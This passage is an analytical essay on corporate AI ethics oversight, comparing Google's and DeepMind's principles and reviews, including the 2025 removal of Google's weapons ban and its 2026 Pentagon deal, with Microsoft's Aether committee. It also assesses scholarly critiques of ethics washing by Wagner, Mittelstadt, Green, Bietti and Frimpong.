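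Google's *Responsible AI* gave several reasons for revising the 2018 principles. AI had turned from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and bodies such as the G7 had since published common frameworks. *Responsible AI* also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. It called for companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The first two reasons are good ones for revising a document from 2018, but only the argument about competition and security explains why the ban on weapons had to be removed.

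Google's revised principles still include some restraints. Quartz quoted a new promise of "appropriate human oversight" and of efforts to align AI with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google also kept its test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018 that test applied alongside an outright exclusion of weapons. Without that exclusion, a weapons project could now in principle pass the test and be allowed.

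The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objected the next day. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) accused Google of breaking its promise and, citing Wired, said the vague new language would allow work on military weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

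### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Google's internal review could still stop a military project after the change. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, but withdrew on 11 February 2026. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

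In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision and control. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Google also can't see how its models are used on a classified network that is cut off from the internet.

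The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, had signed a letter against such a deal. The number later reached about 1,000. Google had backed down over Maven, but this time it did not. A former employee who had resigned in 2018 told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff's bargaining position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had accepted similar terms.

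The 2018 principles might also have allowed the deal, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and injuring people is not its principal purpose. The drone contest would have been much harder to reconcile with the 2018 text, and Google left it anyway. The 2025 rewriting probably mattered less for permitting the deal than for removing the clearest rule that opponents of the April agreement could have quoted.

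The dispute continued into the autumn. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of a BBC report, described the resignation the same month of the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who said that Google seemed unable to control or veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google replied that it reviewed public-sector contracts consistently, including for compliance with its AI Principles. The revised principles therefore remained company policy late in 2026, with no general ban on weapons or surveillance.

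### Whether the principles bound DeepMind

In 2018 DeepMind was a sister company of Google under Alphabet, and Google's original principles did not mention DeepMind. DeepMind and Hassabis made a separate pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

How Google's principles applied to DeepMind became clearer in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its main AI research team. DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council took over the ethical review of the most advanced models, including Gemini. At a staff meeting in January 2026, according to Claw Times, DeepMind's head of global affairs said the company had a "robust process" for judging defence partnerships against Google's principles. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves the release of models, and says the principles guide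 the expert reviews of Google's AI launches. The principles therefore now apply to DeepMind as company policy, but it is mostly DeepMind's own staff who apply them to its models.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, sought stronger oversight. Before Google signed the Pentagon agreement, he proposed a review body to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner later wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under his online name, turntrout, that they let the proposal lapse until the deal was done. He also objected to Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles", since Hassabis had co-signed the post that removed the weapons ban. Turner is plainly right that the published commitments changed, though Hassabis may have meant that the underlying values were the same.

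### Aether's founding and members

Sources give different dates for the founding of Microsoft's Aether (AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research) committee. Microsoft's 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI* says 2016. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* says that Eric Horvitz, who led Microsoft's research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, formed it in 2017, and Axios's chronology points to the summer of that year. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, says that he and Smith founded it in 2016 but calls 2017 its first year. Most likely, they agreed to form it in 2016 and it began work in 2017, which makes 2017 the better date for comparing it with other ethics bodies. Some news reports treated it as new in March 2018 because chief executive Satya Nadella publicised it then.

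Horvitz chaired the committee, and by 2019 more than 100 Microsoft employees from research, engineering, law and policy were taking part. Most of the detailed work took place in groups on particular subjects: sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, explaining AI decisions, reliability and safety, how people interact with AI, and good engineering practice. Besides writing advice, some of these groups helped to produce Fairlearn and InterpretML, software tools that developers can use to check a model for bias or work out how it reached a result.

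Aether's members all came from within Microsoft. The committee advised the company's senior leadership and had unusually good access to it, with Smith as a co-founder and one of the committee's executive leads.

### The sensitive-uses review

In 2017 Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed three criteria for deciding which products and sales needed special examination. A project was sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of:

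- causing serious physical or psychological injury
- affecting a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, education or health care
- restricting human rights

The second criterion would have covered the lending system that Google Cloud refused.

Reviewers examined each sensitive case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. They passed new or difficult cases to the full committee. If important questions remained, Aether took them to senior leadership, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. The reviewers could therefore hold up a project, but executives who were also responsible for Microsoft's sales decided the hardest cases.

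At a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, Horvitz said that "significant sales have been cut off" as a result of this work. He added that Microsoft had attached conditions to other sales, for example by forbidding a customer to use a product for face recognition. OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up “significant sales” over AI ethics concerns* reported that Microsoft had clarified to Business Insider that it had not ended any deals with existing customers, so Horvitz must have meant sales to potential ones. CIO Dive also amended its article to reflect his remarks and referred to potential customers.

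Hardly any of this can be checked. Neither Horvitz nor Microsoft named a customer, gave the number of refusals or said what the sales were worth. "Significant" could mean one large contract or several small ones, and potential sales are harder to trace than cancelled ones because there may never have been a contract. Horvitz also chaired the committee whose success he was describing. In the claim's favour, it has been consistent, and his website still says that reviews led Microsoft to decline some customers and limit what others could do. Smith also published a policy in 2018 against selling facial recognition for uses that would encroach on democratic freedoms and human rights, and Microsoft has said that Aether contributed to its decisions on that technology.

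### The transfer to the Office of Responsible AI

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent department under Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel. The office took over the sensitive-uses review. It also sets company-wide rules, helps teams and customers follow them, and works on public policy. The office and Aether's experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which turns Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements for product teams. Aether kept its advisory role but no longer helped run reviews.

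The best-documented sensitive-uses case seems to have spanned this change. It concerned Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people with impaired speech but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Crampton told Reuters that the review panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before allowing a full release in February 2021, so the review must have begun by early 2019. The panel required Microsoft to verify the consent of anyone whose voice a customer wanted to copy, and a team trained in the company's policy had to approve each purchase.

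Google Cloud's committee refused an entire category of business after a few weeks. Microsoft's panel took far longer and approved the product with conditions. These are single cases that the companies chose to disclose, so they are weak evidence of which procedure was stricter overall. The Microsoft case does show that the review could delay a finished product for a long time, a power that DeepMind Ethics & Society is not known to have had.

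### The 2023 layoffs

Microsoft's AI division also had an ethics and society team with a similar purpose, which helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products. It was separate from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, and had no connection with DeepMind Ethics & Society. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation cut it to about seven in October 2022, and that Microsoft eliminated it on 6 March 2023.

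Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October cut, in which vice-president John Montgomery told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. He refused a request to reconsider, saying the pressures remained the same. The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles. Employees said Microsoft had ignored their two main proposals, to block artists' names and to create a marketplace for the artists' work. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to their concerns.

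Microsoft explained the layoffs by saying that responsibility for ethics had spread through the company. It said it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and to the Office of Responsible AI, and a spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that this had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective". This is a reasonable way to organise the work, and the office survived. But in recorded remarks, Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the earlier cut, which the public statements did not mention. Bryson, the former ATEAC member, told Meyer that Microsoft's approach was probably not stable in the long term without a central team.

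### Aether in 2025 and 2026

Aether also survived the layoffs. In August 2026 Horvitz's website still described it as active and focused on new and difficult questions. The committee organises studies in which experts from across Microsoft spend weeks or months on one technology and report to senior leadership. Earlier studies examined GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 months before their general release. A 2019 Aether project on proving where images and recordings come from eventually led to Content Credentials, a technical standard that many companies now support.

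These are useful contributions, and the work on media has had more visible results than anything known from DeepMind Ethics & Society. There is much less evidence about Aether's influence on Microsoft's most contentious sales. Microsoft and other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and Nolan's account of those agreements does not mention a sensitive-uses review.

### A rule that can change and refusals that nobody can count

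Google removed its ban on weapons less than seven years after publishing it. Because the ban was public, critics could see exactly when it disappeared and compare the new text with the old, but they could not make Google keep it because the company needed nobody's permission to change its principles.

Microsoft's criteria have been more stable, and have hardly changed since 2017, according to Horvitz's website. But the criteria only determine which cases reviewers examine, and the decisions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many sales the committee refuses. Much of Google's review is also hidden from outsiders. Google disclosed that its team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, but not how many projects it stopped, and it publicly gave a different reason for leaving the drone contest. Either company could publish its annual number of refusals without naming customers. Such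 a figure from Microsoft would have made Horvitz's claim about "significant sales" fairly easy to check.

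## What analysts concluded about company ethics bodies

Companies disclosed little about what their ethics bodies had stopped, so researchers mostly had to judge the bodies on other evidence. Some compared published principles, others looked at how companies had designed the bodies, and a few talked to people who worked in them. Their verdicts were mostly unfavourable, but some rest on much better evidence than others.

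### The growth of written principles

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents setting out AI principles. Two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Because the analysis covered only prominent documents, the figures show a sharp rise in statements that attracted attention, but not how many existed in total.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to cover the whole field with a scoping review, which maps the available material on a subject instead of testing one hypothesis. They found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The sample included the principles of DeepMind Ethics & Society, Google, Microsoft and the Partnership on AI. The United States and Britain together produced 34, and no African or South American country produced any.

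The reviewers then sorted the contents by ethical principle. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The same terms also had different meanings across documents. Transparency could refer to source code, the use of people's data, the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some recommendations conflicted. For example, developers can reduce bias by collecting larger and more varied data, but this is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to who should enforce the principles and recommendations.

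Neither count measured whether organizations kept their promises, such as being transparent. The 84 documents include the principles of DeepMind Ethics & Society, which disappeared without a public explanation. The growth in numbers could reflect real concern about AI, a wish to look concerned, or both.

### Ethics as an alternative to regulation

Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, had a less charitable explanation for the growth. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), he argued that companies and governments often treated ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. His main government example was the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for people to apply those rights to technology. In non-binding guidelines, they would become "potential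 fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce.

Wagner's company example was DeepMind. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed that the company behaved ethically, while avoiding any responsibility for the Royal Free case. According to Wagner, she blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

Wagner's account of one panel speaker is weak evidence about a whole unit. He named neither the speaker nor the event, and he paraphrased her remarks. Someone defending her employer in public may not speak for her colleagues, and what she said on a panel reveals little about the unit's research. DeepMind's leaders had already publicly admitted getting part of the Royal Free work wrong. She was also partly right, since the regulator had ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. Wagner's general argument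 could be right without this example.

He also proposed a way to tell serious ethical frameworks from empty ones. A "thick" approach meets at least six conditions, and a "thin" one does not. Wagner wrote that DeepMind had failed to address many of them, but he did not go through them one by one. The launch material provides most of the evidence for doing so, along with interviews by Temperton (2017), in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, an article for WIRED UK. On this evidence, DeepMind Ethics & Society did not fully meet any of the six conditions when it opened:

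| Wagner's condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with all relevant stakeholders | Partly met | DeepMind drew up the principles with the fellows, other academics and civil society, and Legassick and Harding invited comments. Nothing shows that it consulted patients or other people its products affected. |
| A mechanism for independent outside oversight | Partly met | The fellows could speak freely and were to help oversee the unit's research strategy and programme. They had no known power to overrule the unit, and their role did not extend to DeepMind's products. |
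| Transparency about how and why the body makes decisions | Unmet | The unit promised to publish its research and disclose whom it funded. It did not promise to explain how it chose its topics or grant recipients. |
| A stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing them | Partly met | The unit published five principles, but they mostly concerned research, and DeepMind did not explain why it had chosen these over others. Nobody could yet know whether they would stay the same. |
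| Ethics must not replace fundamental or human rights | Unknown | Suleyman told Temperton that he wanted AI systems to respect human rights and equality laws. DeepMind described no safeguard, and no known case put this to the test. |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and what happens if they conflict | Unmet | Legassick and Harding did not mention any law or regulator in their announcement, three months after the ruling on the Royal Free. |

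By Wagner's standard this was a thin approach, because all six conditions are minimum requirements. Whether the unit met the oversight condition is debatable. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics was stricter in its response to the launch, writing that a unit inside DeepMind would lack the independence needed to build public confidence, though it expected the unit to be an important source of knowledge. The last condition is the most embarrassing to miss, since the Royal Free case was about the law and DeepMind could have met the condition with a page of text.

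None of Wagner's conditions requires an ethics body to have the power to stop a product, so a research unit could consult widely, publish everything and meet them all without changing anything its company sells. The Google Cloud committee that refused to build a lending system would fail several of the conditions, since it worked in private and had no outside oversight. They are therefore a better measure of whether outsiders have reason to trust a body than of whether the body has any effect.

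### What ethics staff told researchers

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd provided better evidence for part of Wagner's argument. For an ethnography that Green quotes at length, they observed and talked to people who do ethics work in Silicon Valley. At ethics events and workshops, they routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off more government regulation. Wagner had inferred this motive from a few public statements.

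The staff worked under the assumption that "market success trumps ethics". They felt they had to connect ethical principles to their company's revenue, and they looked for new practices the company could realistically adopt. A senior researcher at one technology company said an ethics process had to add value, or colleagues would see it only as a roadblock and ignore it "because they do not have to". Google's Responsible Innovation team had the same problem, since most product teams could choose whether to request a review.

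Metcalf, Moss and boyd concluded that showing how seriously a company took ethics had become a more important sign of ethical practice than changing a product. Their ethnography can show how this happens but not how common it is. The participants were also describing their own frustrations, and staff who had quietly won an argument might have less to say. Still, the participants were much closer to companies' decisions than researchers who counted documents.

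### The comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute asked whether principles could work in AI as they do in medicine. Medical ethics rests on four widely taught principles: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Most AI guidelines resemble them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance is misleading because medicine also has four things that AI development lacks:

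- **A common aim:** doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, meaning that they must put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect, and their companies answer mainly to shareholders.
- **A professional history:** the American Medical Association has revised its code since 1847, and scandals such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners led to specific new rules. Codes for software engineers are short and theoretical by comparison.
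- **Proven methods for applying principles:** hospitals have ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents from earlier cases. AI developers have to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires.
- **Accountability:** a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and patients can sue. A computing association can expel a member, who can then carry on working as before.

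Mittelstadt also cited two studies of whether codes change behaviour, which the counts of documents could not measure. One found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. The other, a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies, found that simply having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

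Mittelstadt therefore recommended independent ethical audits, binding accountability and more study of real commercial systems. He also suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI, starting with products such as facial recognition for police. He disclosed that DeepMind had once funded some of his conference travel, though this does not appear to have softened his criticism.

One reply, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), accepted most of Mittelstadt's diagnosis. It conceded that companies' principles were vague and provided little accountability, but proposed using them as a standard for internal audits. A company's own auditors would check each system against the company's declared principles before release. Google's reviewers did roughly this when they rejected the lending system. That case counts against Mittelstadt's remark that developers give up nothing by signing up to a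 vague code, since Google gave up business it wanted. But it is consistent with the meta-analysis, because the principles had an effect once somebody had the authority to enforce them. An internal audit still depends on the company's willingness to keep the principles and accept the auditors' findings.

### Green's three limits

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, combined many of these criticisms into a broader case against technology ethics as companies practise it. He argued that its principles are vague and toothless, that it focuses on individual engineers and product design, and that companies absorb it into their existing business strategies. He believed these limits together allow ethics washing.

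Green was right about the vagueness, but he went too far in writing that company ethics boards and principles lack the authority to veto projects. Google Cloud's committee had vetoed a project in 2020, and Horvitz said that Microsoft had cut off sales because of Aether's work. A fairer criticism is that such vetoes seem to be rare and that the company can take the power away.

He argued that engineers cannot use good design to fix harms that come from a company's business model or market power. Better ethics training will not help an engineer whose managers have already decided what to build. This applies only partly to DeepMind Ethics & Society, which planned to study economic inequality and AI governance as well as help technologists. But none of its published themes specifically covered how Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, makes money.

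Green's best example of a company absorbing ethics is Google's treatment of its Ethical AI team. The team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. By Green's account, Google tried to make them retract the paper and later fired them both. Journalists then found that Google had expanded its review of research on "sensitive topics" and had told some researchers to strike a positive tone. This is troubling for in-house research units, because publishing was their main power. No similar case has come to light at DeepMind Ethics & Society.

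Green also described how industry can weaken ethical rules outside companies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where records show that only 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger, a dissatisfied member, said he was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed from the final guidelines.

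The critics' conclusions are less independent than they might seem. Green relied on Jobin and colleagues, Mittelstadt, the Silicon Valley ethnography and Ochigame's account of the Partnership on AI, and several later writers cited the same few works. The overall conclusion may well be right, but it is supported by fewer separate findings than the number of articles suggests.

### The case against dismissing ethics

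By 2020 some scholars thought the criticism had gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepted that ethics washing was increasing, but objected to reducing ethics to company boards and self-regulation. She called this "ethics bashing" and attributed it to three misunderstandings: that moral philosophy is a kind of public relations, that it competes with political organising, and that it is too academic to help with practical problems.

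Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, wrote that ethics as large technology companies use it "does worse than nothing". They objected to what companies had made of ethics, but not to ethics in Bietti's sense, as a form of inquiry that aims at a better world. They also objected to a funding system that leaves researchers financially dependent on the organisations they are supposed to hold to account.

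Bietti's argument is persuasive as a defence of moral philosophy, but it gives little support to company ethics bodies, because a company may not listen to the philosophers it employs even if they have useful things to say about AI. Her argument does help explain what critics lose by dismissing ethics altogether. Anyone who says that ethics washing is wrong is making an ethical judgement and needs some way to defend it.

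Wagner moved towards a similar position in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021), which argued that ethics should be the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. Delacroix and Wagner took British health care as a model because professional ethics and law have developed together there. They still criticised companies, writing that the real purpose of ethics boards was political, to prevent or limit regulation.

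Two of the fellows at DeepMind's unit, Diane Coyle and Nick Bostrom, defended it most directly. Coyle told Temperton that people could be "too cynical" about Google's ownership of DeepMind, and that she believed the company sincerely wanted to do good research. She also argued that questions about AI involve several disciplines, while universities reward academics for staying within one, so a company could provide a forum that universities found hard to create.

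Bostrom said that DeepMind deserved applause for taking the initiative. He said he would have worried if any one company, government or academic had been the only voice on the ethics of AI, but there were many voices. He also said that people should pay more attention over time to those who produced useful research.

Coyle and Bostrom were both defending a project they had agreed to advise, and they spoke at its launch, before it had produced anything. But they were unpaid and free to criticise it. Coyle's argument about universities is good and does not depend on DeepMind's sincerity. Bostrom's suggestion that people judge such bodies by their research is also fair, but DeepMind Ethics & Society does badly by that standard, since it is hard even to tell which papers were its own.

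Suleyman gave a different reason for having the unit inside the company. He told Temperton that DeepMind needed anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in bias working directly with its researchers and software teams, because reading an outsider's paper would not change how they thought. This is the best argument for an internal body, and the Silicon Valley ethnography does not refute it. But *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a news report on the launch, said the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the staff building DeepMind's products and would not help create them. If so, the unit depended on the company as an internal body does, but lacked much of the access that was supposed to justify that dependence.

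### Evidence from 2026

Competition in AI has become much fiercer since these scholars wrote. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined how this has affected ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He proposed the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company's ethics procedures remain but lose their influence over decisions. Unlike ethics washing, which raises doubts about a company's sincerity, suppression can happen even at a sincere company, because deadlines get shorter and reviewers cannot delay a release.

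Frimpong compared the four companies using company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. He looked at what ethics structures each company had, how much authority these had, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened as a result. Frimpong found that all four companies had visible ethics structures, but that these had limited power over important decisions when the company was in a hurry.

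The method cannot support a firm conclusion about how common this is. Frimpong chose companies partly for their documented ethics controversies, so he was likely to find problems. He worked alone, interviewed nobody and had no access to internal records, so his evidence would not include concerns that staff raised and settled privately. He acknowledged most of these limits and presented the study as a way to develop a theory.

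Microsoft is the weakest of Frimpong's four cases. He admitted that evidence of conflict there was "less visible" but still included the company in the pattern, mostly because it faced the same commercial pressure as the others. Platformer obtained a recording in which a vice-president explained cuts to an ethics team by the need to release OpenAI's models quickly. That recording supports Frimpong's theory better than anything in his own account of Microsoft. However, Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, so oversight can still occasionally change decisions at a company under intense pressure.

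The idea of suppression is still useful because it fits changes that ethics washing explains poorly. For example, Google's Responsible Innovation team had real influence for several years before the company broke it up, which would be strange if the team had only ever been for show.

Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, also responded to the critics. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, he shared their disdain for ethics washing but denied that ethics must always oppose AI. He argued that blaming AI or its producers can be a way for people to avoid looking at their own values and their behaviour as consumers. This is a reasonable warning against self-righteousness, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular company's reviewers have enough power.

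Frimpong recommended that regulators examine whether safety reviewers are independent, whom they report to and whether they can veto a release. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors, a different approach to oversight.
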